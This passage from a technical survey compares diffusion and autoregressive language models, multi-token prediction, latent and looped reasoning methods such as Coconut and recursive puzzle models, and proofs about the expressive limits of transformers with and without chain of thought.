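The most careful matched comparison is by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 transformers of 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters on the same collection of text. For each type of model, they found the best size at five computing budgets and fitted a curve of loss against compute. On these curves, whole-text masked diffusion reaches a loss of about 2.78 per token after 10²⁰ arithmetic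 operations. The autoregressive model reaches the same loss after about 8 × 10¹⁸, so diffusion needs 12.8 times as much compute.

An earlier, widely cited estimate was 16 times. Wang and colleagues found a similar figure, 17.8, when they scored the diffusion models as if they filled in blanks in random order. When they scored the same models in order of confidence, which is how people run them, the figure fell to 12.8. The gap narrowed further with blocks, in a design that uses one part of the network to read finished text and another to fill in the blanks.

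| Type of diffusion model | Training compute needed, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The closer a model comes to writing from left to right, the less computation it takes to train. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. Part of the reason may be that a left-to-right model has fewer different predictions to learn. In a five-token sentence, it has four, while a masked model may have to predict any of the five tokens from any selection of the other four, which makes 80.

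Average accuracy on eight benchmarks broadly followed the same ranking, with the autoregressive model first. Those benchmarks cover reading, science questions and common sense, but include no puzzles where early commitment hurts. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. The study is strong evidence about how efficiently these models learn to predict text, but weak evidence about how well they plan.

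A smaller experiment, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model of the same size on the same data for the same number of steps. The diffusion model took only 4.7% longer to train. This is compatible with the larger gap above, because a training step can take about as long and still improve a diffusion model less. The autoregressive model learned faster but started to overfit earlier, fitting its training text at the expense of new text. That difference may favour diffusion when text is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which masked diffusion overtook autoregressive models after many passes over a limited dataset.

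### Sudoku against everything else

In tests by Bertolani and colleagues, Dream scored 75% on Sudoku and Qwen3-8B scored 8%. The other scores from these tests help to interpret Dream's result.

| Model | How it writes | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 87.4% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 8% |
| Dream | Diffusion over the whole text | 77.8% | 57.9% | 71.7% | 75% |
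| LLaDA | Diffusion over the whole text | 65.4% | 33.5% | 65.8% | 46% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Diffusion in blocks | 82.4% | 50.0% | 64.1% | 28% |
| Fast-dLLM | Diffusion in blocks | 83.4% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 1% |

LLaDA was not built from an autoregressive model and still solved 46% of the puzzles, so Dream's ability can't come only from Qwen2.5. The models that write in blocks did much worse. That fits the idea that the benefit comes from working on the whole grid at once, but the models also differ in their training.

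Sudoku scores depend heavily on the set-up. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) found that LLaDA solved only 7% to 12% of 4×4 grids. In *CaLR*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that after training on 200 such puzzles, LLaDA solved 77% and the autoregressive Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.6%. Their own method, which penalizes a diffusion model for relying on later steps of an argument to work out earlier ones, raised LLaDA's score to 88%. This lead over Llama is the largest advantage for diffusion in these tests. The paper's figures need caution, though, because its text reports 58.36% for the method on GSM8K and its results table reports 88.20%.

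Dream also used far more computation to produce its answers. On GSM8K, Bertolani and colleagues measured about 23,700 trillion operations for Dream and 19.5 trillion for Qwen3-8B, or roughly 1,200 times as many for Dream. Dream ran its whole network over the full text about once for every token. Fast-dLLM, which writes in blocks, used only 1.7 times as many operations as Qwen3-8B.

A Sudoku solution is easy to check, so a comparison at equal compute might give the autoregressive model many attempts at each puzzle. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 17 attempts would solve about 76% of puzzles. Bertolani and colleagues did not test this, and the estimate may be too high, since Qwen3-8B might solve the same few easy puzzles every time.

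### What happens when an autoregressive model writes the plan?

St Sauver proposes that diffusion models are weak at step-by-step reasoning because they have to coordinate distant parts of an answer while almost all of it is still blank, whereas an autoregressive model finishes each step before it writes the next. To test this, he had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the answer. He then put the same plans in the prompts of LLaDA and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about the same number of parameters.

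| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, without and with a plan | LLaDA, without and with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.0% → 87.7% | 75.6% → 87.2% |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 43.0% → 49.6% | 35.8% → 41.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 45.7% → 47.0% | 37.2% → 50.0% |
| Countdown | 19.1% → 31.2% | 19.1% → 31.2% |

On GSM8K, the plans helped LLaDA about twice as much as Llama and almost closed the gap between them. A plan with a plausible but wrong strategy cut LLaDA's score to 59.3%, while changing the numbers in a good plan left it at 74.5%, close to its starting score. Doubling the number of passes without a plan added only 3.7 points. LLaDA gained nothing from plans it wrote itself, and plans from Llama 3.1 8B made it slightly worse.

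Some of LLaDA's larger gain could reflect its lower starting point. St Sauver checked this with a compressed version of Llama that scored 73.2% on its own. Plans raised its score by 7.1 points, compared with 5.7 for the full version and 11.6 for LLaDA. The compressed model sometimes repeated itself, which probably reduced its gain. Some plans also contained the correct answer, but he estimates that this accounts for at most 1.4 of LLaDA's 11.6 points.

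Countdown bears more directly on the critique of autoregression, because a wrong first step can ruin the whole solution. The diffusion model had no visible advantage on it. Both models solved 49 of the 256 puzzles alone and 80 with a plan. The exact match is partly luck, since over five runs LLaDA averaged 17.7% alone and 37.1% with plans of up to 150 tokens. The two models were trained on different data, so diffusion could still have a benefit that poorer training hid. The tie is still evidence against the idea that writing from left to right was the main thing holding Llama back.

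Berrayana and colleagues reversed the roles, with LLaDA writing the plan and a smaller Llama model giving the answer. Plans in ordinary text raised the smaller model's score on the easiest level of DART, a mathematics benchmark, from 44.5% to 53.5%, but lowered it on the hardest level from 36.5% to 27.0%. Passing the plan as internal vectors instead gave scores of 36.0% to 54.0% on the hardest level, depending on the plan's length. But this method used a connecting network trained on thousands of DART problems, so the gain isn't clear evidence that diffusion models plan better.

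### Replacing a token after writing it

Newer diffusion models can change their minds, which the basic method does not allow. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, introduced token editing. As *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes the procedure, on each pass the model also makes a fresh prediction for every position it has already filled. If its top choice *x*\* differs from the current token and its probability exceeds a threshold τ, the program swaps the tokens:

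$$x_i\leftarrow x^{*}\quad\text{if}\quad p(x^{*}\mid z)>\tau\ \text{ and }\ x^{*}\neq x_i$$

A model that has written "7 × 8 = 54" can therefore replace the 54 with 56. *Targeted Remasking* proposes turning a doubtful token back into a blank so that the model can fill it in again later. LLaDA2.1 can revise tokens only until their block is finished, so it can't correct an error that becomes apparent in a later block.

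Diffusion models that edit their text also share a problem with autoregressive models, which learn from human text but must continue their own. LLaDA2.1 learned to edit from texts with random wrong words, but in use it has to correct its own fluent, confident mistakes. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small version of the model on its own drafts instead. This generally improved accuracy with fewer edits, and it reduced errors such as miscopying the last digit of an answer after correct reasoning. A model that can revise its text therefore still has to learn which of its own tokens are wrong.

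### Faster systems, not better reasoners

Commercial diffusion models compete mainly on speed. The startup Inception reports that its Mercury 2, released in February 2026, writes 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to company figures in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, it answers in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2* makes a more modest claim about quality, describing it as "competitive with leading speed-optimized models". That would put Mercury 2 level with small, fast models, most of them autoregressive, but the claim doesn't cover the strongest models.

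Google's first experiment, Gemini Diffusion, appeared in May 2025. Google put its speed at 1,479 tokens per second, according to The Decoder, and its benchmark scores roughly matched those of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest models. In *DiffusionGemma* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison recalls measuring 857 tokens per second when he tried it.

Its successor, DiffusionGemma, came out in June 2026 with open weights. It writes about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). An autoregressive model serving one user spends most of its time moving weights from memory to the processor, again for every token. DiffusionGemma produces a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, so each transfer yields around 20 tokens. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) explain in Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, that this advantage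 shrinks in busy data centres, where autoregressive models can serve many users in each pass, and that diffusion may then cost more to run.

DiffusionGemma also provides the strongest result for the autoregressive side, because it began as Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with the same transformer backbone. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag acknowledge that its output is worse overall and recommend Gemma 4 where quality matters most. Google reports that DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 88.3% for Gemma 4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to diffusion, because Google converted a model built for left-to-right writing, used less than a tenth of its original training tokens, and optimized the result for speed. A diffusion model trained from scratch with Gemma 4's full training budget might do better, but Google has not published one.

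A small independent study, *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), found that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 performed about equally well. On GSM8K, DiffusionGemma scored 66% to 73% and Gemma 4 scored 70%. Each test had about 30 questions, so each score has a standard error of around 8 points, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Which critiques do these results touch?

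The Sudoku results support a narrow critique of autoregression, that writing from left to right seriously handicaps models of around 8 billion parameters on puzzles where every part constrains every other. If autoregression were the main reason language models fall short of human ability, diffusion models should also outperform autoregressive models in mathematics and programming, but they have not.

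These results weaken LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, because removing the left-to-right order has not brought the general improvement we would expect if he were right. They are not evidence against his own proposal of planning in an abstract representation, because diffusion language models still work on the words themselves.

LLaDA and Dream are transformers and solve many of the Sudoku puzzles, which weakens the claim that transformers are to blame for failures on Sudoku. The results don't affect the critique of text-only training, because both models in most of these comparisons learned mainly from text. LLaDA's success refutes the claim that no gradient-trained network can solve a Sudoku, but it does not answer critics who say that such networks need too much data, since LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

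## What changes when a model predicts several tokens at once or reasons without writing words?

Diffusion changes the order in which a model generates text. Other researchers have mostly kept the left-to-right order and changed what a model predicts during training, or how much it computes between written tokens. These changes have made models faster and sometimes more accurate, but each leaves much of the current paradigm in place.

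### Predicting several tokens during training

A standard language model ends in an output head, a component that turns the internal vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Multi-token prediction adds more heads, which predict the tokens after that. The idea goes back to at least 2018, but the version that spread to large models comes from Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. After reading "Mary", their model with four heads predicts "had", "a", "little" and "lamb" at once. With *n* heads, the loss adds up the penalties for all *n* predictions at every position:

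$$L_n=-\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Multi-token training has a model predict the next *n* tokens at once, and setting *n* to 1 gives ordinary next-token training. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that next-token training concentrates on local patterns and neglects the few hard decisions. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* gives a clear example, a path-finding task where a model learns to look up each next node without working out which path leads to the goal. An extra output head that must predict the third node before the model is given the second can't use this shortcut.

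To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed a layer from the shared part of the network for every head they added. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems than the next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The smallest multi-token models did worse than next-token models of the same size. Results on ordinary language were mixed too. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model with two heads did better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training and worse after 500 billion.

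Developers normally discard the extra heads after training, and the model writes one token at a time. Using all the heads directly would bring back the "New Angeles" problem of diffusion models, because each head predicts its token independently of the others. Developers who keep the heads use them for speculative decoding instead. The extra heads draft the next few tokens, the model runs once over the whole draft, and the next-token head checks each drafted token. The program keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check. The resulting text follows the same probabilities as text written one token at a time, but the model produces it up to three times faster.

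The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method in a leading model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model predicts two tokens at a time and accepts the second 85% to 90% of the time, which makes it write 1.8 times as fast. Each of DeepSeek's prediction modules builds on the output of the one before, and *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that this keeps the model autoregressive. DeepSeek also credits the method with better performance, but according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek's test of the method did not account for the extra training time.

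*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent models that use multi-token prediction. Teoh tested the method by training models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on about 31.5 billion tokens, with three extra prediction heads. The table gives his results for the largest size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

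| Measure | Next-token training | Standard multi-token training | Teoh's modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 56.75% | 56.80% | 57.31% |
| School maths (GSM8K), after further training | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500), after further training | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Writing speed | 1 | 1.74 times | 1.76 times |

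Standard multi-token training made the model much faster and hardly better. Teoh traces the problem to the signal that the extra heads send back through the network. For a head that predicts "lamb" two words early, this signal splits into two parts:

$$W^{\top}(p-x)=W^{\top}(p-q)+W^{\top}(q-x)$$

Here *p* is the early prediction, *q* is the model's prediction after it has read the words in between, *x* marks the actual token, and *W* is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores. The first part trains the head to anticipate the model's own later prediction. The second part is noisy because it depends on which token happened to come next, and it made up about 80% of the signal reaching the shared layers. Teoh's version removes the second part from those layers.

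Teoh trained every model on the same number of tokens, but each multi-token model used about 26% more computation per token, so a next-token model given the same total computation might match the improved scores. Two other studies of small models found standard multi-token training slightly harmful. In *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025), it lowered average accuracy from 43.3% to 42.5%, and *KORMo* (2025) concluded that next-token training was the better general objective at small scale. These findings are consistent with those of Gloeckle and colleagues, who saw gains only in larger models.

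### Predicting one vector in place of several tokens

The method in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also changes how the model writes. A separate network first learns to compress a short run of tokens into one vector and to recover the tokens from it. The language model then predicts the next vector, and the separate network turns it back into words. *Physical Transformer* (2026) reports that a run is usually four tokens long and that more than 99.9% of the tokens are recovered correctly. At that length, a 1,000-token answer takes 250 steps.

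Taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Suppose a vector is wrong whenever at least one of its four tokens would have been wrong. Its error rate in LeCun's formula is then 1 − (1 − *e*)⁴, and 250 such steps have the same chance of success as 1,000 single tokens. The method would make answers more reliable only if the model made fewer mistakes choosing four tokens together than choosing them one at a time.

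Predicting vectors instead of tokens also means giving up next-token probabilities. A model can list a probability for every token in a vocabulary, but not for every possible vector, so the usual loss doesn't apply. Training instead uses the energy score, which compares vectors sampled from the model with the correct one. Perplexity can't be computed either, so the developers had to invent a substitute measure. They report better performance for a given amount of computation, but the new measure makes comparisons with ordinary models harder. The model is still autoregressive, since each vector depends on those before it.

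### Does next-token prediction prevent planning ahead?

A model that produces one token at a time can still take later tokens into account. For example, it can choose better between "a" and "an" if it already has some information about the noun. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary autoregressive models contain a great deal of information about tokens beyond the next one. The study made small additions to a trained model to draft later tokens from this information, and measured how many of them matched the model's own next-token predictions.

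Researchers have also found unwritten intermediate steps inside ordinary models. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Yang and colleagues on questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where Mozart was born?" The intermediate answer, "Austria", can be read from the model's internal vectors even though the model never writes it.

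These findings refute the strong claim that next-token training leaves a model with no information about later words. They are weaker evidence of planning in the strict sense of choosing an early word because of a later one. After "Mary had a", a model may hold information about "lamb" just because the phrase is common.

The evidence still supports a milder criticism, that next-token training seems to develop less foresight than a network of the same kind could learn. Gloeckle and colleagues found that extra heads trained from the start predicted later tokens much better than heads added to a finished next-token model. In the path-finding task, next-token training produced almost no foresight at the first step, where it mattered.

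### Feeding vectors back in place of words

When a model writes out its reasoning, it turns its internal vector into a token at each step and then reads that token back in. Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a method called Coconut that skips the token. If *h*ₜ is the final vector at position *t*, and *E* is the input to the next position, then

$$E_{t+1}=\text{embedding of the chosen token (ordinary model)},\qquad E_{t+1}=h_t\ \text{(Coconut)}$$

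After a fixed number of these latent steps, the model goes back to writing words. Researchers hope that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a token commits the model to one.

The model learns to reason in vectors from written examples. Training starts with fully worked solutions, then replaces the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help predict that text but need not reproduce the missing sentences.

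Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In one test, ProsQA, the model reads a description of a network of invented categories ("every lempus is a...") and must find which chain of them leads to an answer. The researchers also tested versions that kept the staged training but replaced the vectors with a meaningless pause token or removed them.

| Method | School maths (GSM8K) | ProsQA |
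|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Nearly all of Coconut's 20-point lead over written reasoning on ProsQA comes from its staged training rather than from reasoning in vectors. The version with nothing in place of the steps scored 95.5%, so an ordinary transformer could answer these questions, which need up to six steps, without writing the steps down. On GSM8K, the vectors added 10 points over pause tokens, but Coconut still scored almost 9 points below written reasoning, while using about a third as many tokens.

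Researchers disagree about what the vectors contain. Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one latent step and looked at which category it would name next. In one example, it spread its probability over four options, with 33% on the most likely one. After a second step, it put 87% on a category that followed from one of the other three. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) altered the vectors and found that the model's behaviour barely changed, whereas altering written reasoning affected it much more. They conclude that the vectors act as placeholders and that Coconut exploits patterns in the test data. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) criticises researchers across the field for making claims about the content of the vectors while measuring only accuracy and the number of tokens.

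### Running the same layers again

A model can also compute for longer before each token by repeating some of its layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a transformer of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two layers read the text and produce a vector *e* at each position, a block *R* of four layers then runs *r* times, and two final layers predict the next token. Each run of the block updates a working state:

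$$s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,r$$

With 32 loops, the model's eight layers compute as much as 132 layers would without looping. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose how long the finished model computes. The model was still trained to predict the next token, and it still writes from left to right.

With one loop, the model solved none of the GSM8K problems, and with 32 it solved 34.8%. To test whether the loops helped, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 9.0% and the twin 1.8%. The two had the same number of parameters and the same data, but the twin used about a sixteenth as many layers per token. The comparison therefore shows that loops can turn extra computation into better reasoning, but not that they use it better than a larger ordinary model would.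 OLMo-2, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training data as the fully trained looped model, scored 61.9%.

Making the loops work at scale was also difficult. In a first attempt, the vectors at all positions became nearly identical and learning stalled. In a second, the model learned to ignore its working state, so 32 loops gave the same result as one. Rearranging the network's normalization steps and lowering the learning rate solved the problem. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that every loop delays the next token, and that storing the results of each loop separately multiplies the memory needed. Geiping and colleagues had already found that they could reduce memory use by overwriting old results, without lowering their model's score on a test of conversation.

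### Refining a whole answer in a loop

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied looping to puzzles with a network of only 27 million parameters. The network has two modules built from transformer layers, a fast one and a slow one. The fast module updates its state several times, the slow module then updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop restarts this process from the state it has reached, and training updates the weights after each round. The model predicts every cell of the answer grid at once, so it is not autoregressive, and it learns from grids rather than text. Training uses gradients, but calculates them only from each module's last update to save memory.

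After training on 1,000 examples of each puzzle type, the model solved about 55% of very hard Sudoku puzzles and about 75% of 30 × 30 mazes, while the chain-of-thought language models in the comparison solved none. An ordinary transformer of the same size also failed after training on the same 1,000 Sudokus. With 3.8 million training puzzles, the looped model solved nearly all of its test Sudokus and the ordinary transformer only 16.9%, so the loops clearly helped a great deal on this task.

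The model's most noticed result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. The model scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both from early 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, investigated the result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The score fell to 32% on puzzles ARC Prize had kept hidden and was 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*.

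ARC Prize then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two-speed design with a plain transformer of similar size made little difference. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, especially its use in training. Wang and colleagues had also trained the model on the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, in many rotated and recoloured copies, and given each puzzle its own learned label. ARC Prize found that most of the performance came from learning those particular puzzles, and little from skills carried over from other puzzles. The language models in the comparison had no such training on the test puzzles, so the scores measure different things.

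Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reached a similar conclusion about the two modules by building a simpler system. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that alternately improves a working state and a draft answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. More elaborate designs did not help, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a version with more latent features whose accuracy fell from 87.4% to 77.6%. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ask how much of this model's performance comes from its design rather than from extra computation at test time and knowledge of the specific tasks. The question also applies to the original system, which on ARC took a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.

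### Must thought pass through words?

| Method | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Training on the next token alone | Left-to-right writing, transformer, text, gradient training |
| Continuous autoregressive model | Tokens as the unit of prediction | Left-to-right order, transformer, text, gradient training |
| Coconut | Writing out intermediate reasoning | Left-to-right order, transformer, text, gradient training |
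| Recurrent-depth model | A fixed number of layers per token | Left-to-right writing, attention, text, gradient training |
| Hierarchical and Tiny Recursive Models | Left-to-right writing, text as training data, a fixed number of layers | Mostly transformer layers, gradient training |

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, presents latent reasoning as a challenge to the assumption that models must reason in written tokens. Transformers have never relied on written tokens alone, because attention lets each position use the internal vectors at earlier positions as well as the words written there. The looped puzzle models use no words at all, which refutes the claim that a network must put its reasoning into language to solve hard problems.

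Current evidence favours words as the medium for general reasoning. Coconut scored lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, and it learned from written solutions. Geiping and colleagues' model got its best GSM8K scores when it both repeated its layers and wrote out its steps. People can also read written steps, and writing them gives the network more computation per answer without any change to its design. The disadvantage is that they take up space in the model's input. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that Coconut's vectors do too, while repeated layers take up none.

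These results don't settle whether gradient-trained networks can reach human-level ability, because every network involved was trained with gradients. The successes show only that such networks can do particular tasks. When a new method falls behind, as Coconut does on GSM8K, the cause may be the small model, the training schedule or the data. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's result comes closest to answering the criticism that gradient training needs too many examples, since the model learned to solve most of its test mazes from 1,000 examples without any altered copies. But a network trained on mazes can only solve mazes, while a person who learns to solve them already knows many other things.

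## Do proofs about the limits of transformers apply to neural networks in general?

Most proofs about the limits of transformers do not apply to neural networks in general. The best-known ones cover networks that read a whole input and answer after a fixed number of layers. These include transformers that answer immediately and some networks without attention. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state, can avoid these limits, as can transformers that write out their intermediate results.

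### What a network could compute and what training finds

Expressivity is what a network design can compute with some setting of its weights, and learnability is whether training finds such a setting. If a proof shows that no setting works, more data and longer training can't help. Even when a working setting provably exists, training may miss it because gradient descent makes only small local improvements.

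Theorists usually study simple tasks with exact rules. The most popular is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states, even and odd, can answer for a string of any length by starting in the even state and switching states at each 1.

### Parity: possible for transformers, but hard to learn

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first proofs that transformers have such limits. His strongest result assumes hard attention, where each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. For any weights, one can fix a tenth of the bits in a long string so that they hold the heads' attention. The output then depends on at most *c* of the other bits, where *c* does not grow with the length of the string. If the task is to tell whether the number of 1s is even, flipping an ignored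 bit changes the correct answer but not the output, so the network must get some strings wrong. The same argument rules out checking that brackets match. It doesn't rule out recognizing strings made only of 1s, because one head can find a 0, and a single 0 is enough to reject the string.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. For these networks, Hahn had to assume that the network's functions are smooth, and he proved a weaker result, that changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the output by an amount that shrinks like 1/*n*. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, point out that such a network could still give the right answer for every string, though with less confidence as strings get longer. They built one, a two-layer transformer with weights set by hand.

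Its first layer averages the input, which gives *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of 1s, and then marks position *k* in the string. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Comparing the two shows whether the marked position is odd or even. When *n* is even, the final score is

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where *c* is any positive constant. The sign is always right, but the score is tiny. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak fixed this with layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size. It can magnify even a tiny score, so it breaks the smoothness assumption in Hahn's proof, and the network can be as confident as its designer likes. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later construction with three layers.

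Hahn's theorem for hard attention still stands, but transformers with soft attention can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers to do this, but the models did not learn it. A lack of expressive power can't explain the failure, because weights that compute parity exist.

### Rearranging five cups

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit that covers soft attention by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that is the same for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Parity is in TC⁰. One layer of gates tests whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and the next layer alternately adds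 and subtracts the results, giving 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing intermediate steps and its numbers have limited precision. They allow the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to number every position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that don't write intermediate steps place them inside TC⁰.

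The standard example of a problem thought to lie outside TC⁰ is following a long list of rearrangements of five objects. Suppose five cups are in the order A B C D E, and the instructions are to swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The order becomes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. Carrying out the same swaps in reverse order gives E D A B C instead. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough to find the result.

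A parallel computer can still save time by combining instructions in pairs. It works out the joint effect of instructions 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and so on, then pairs up the results. A thousand instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list of instructions will need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

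A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, as parity does. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why experts doubt this. The class NC¹ contains problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of rearrangements of five objects. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could follow such a list at every length, they could solve everything in NC¹, and NC¹ would be the same as the class of problems those circuits can solve. Most theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it, so the limit is conditional on their being different. The argument needs at least five objects, because rearrangements of four or fewer break down into a few stages of counting, which threshold gates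 can do.

A recurrent network doesn't have this difficulty. Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so the network needs 120 internal states and a table giving the next state for each state and instruction. It reads the instructions one by one, and the same small network works for a list of any length. The drawback is speed, because it must finish each instruction before starting the next.

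The task is less artificial than it looks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it as a general model of state tracking, which means working out the result of changes described in a text, because other state-tracking tasks with a finite number of states can be converted into it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that following a chess game is as hard as tracking the five cups when each move gives only the starting and finishing squares. It may be easier in standard chess notation, which also names the piece. They found a similar difference in stories about people exchanging objects, where one way of writing the problem is provably as hard as the five cups and another is not.

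### What writing out the steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 bound does not cover a transformer that reads its own output, as every chatbot does. In a follow-up, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the intermediate tokens add. For the cups, the transformer writes the current order after each instruction. To produce the next entry it needs only the order it has just written and the next instruction, which attention can find. A small network then looks up the result. If *q* is the order of the cups, σ an instruction and δ the lookup table, each step computes

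$$q_i=\delta(q_{i-1},\sigma_i)$$

Each pass through the layers now solves an easy problem, and the transformer writes *n* + 1 tokens for a list of *n* instructions. The same method works for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. A transformer can do more tasks if it writes more tokens, as the table shows for an input of length *n*.

| Intermediate tokens allowed | What a transformer can solve |
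|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Every task that needs a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The constructions use a slightly altered transformer, in which normalization can apply to part of a vector and a position can't attend to itself. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that their results do not imply that transformers can learn to use the intermediate steps effectively.

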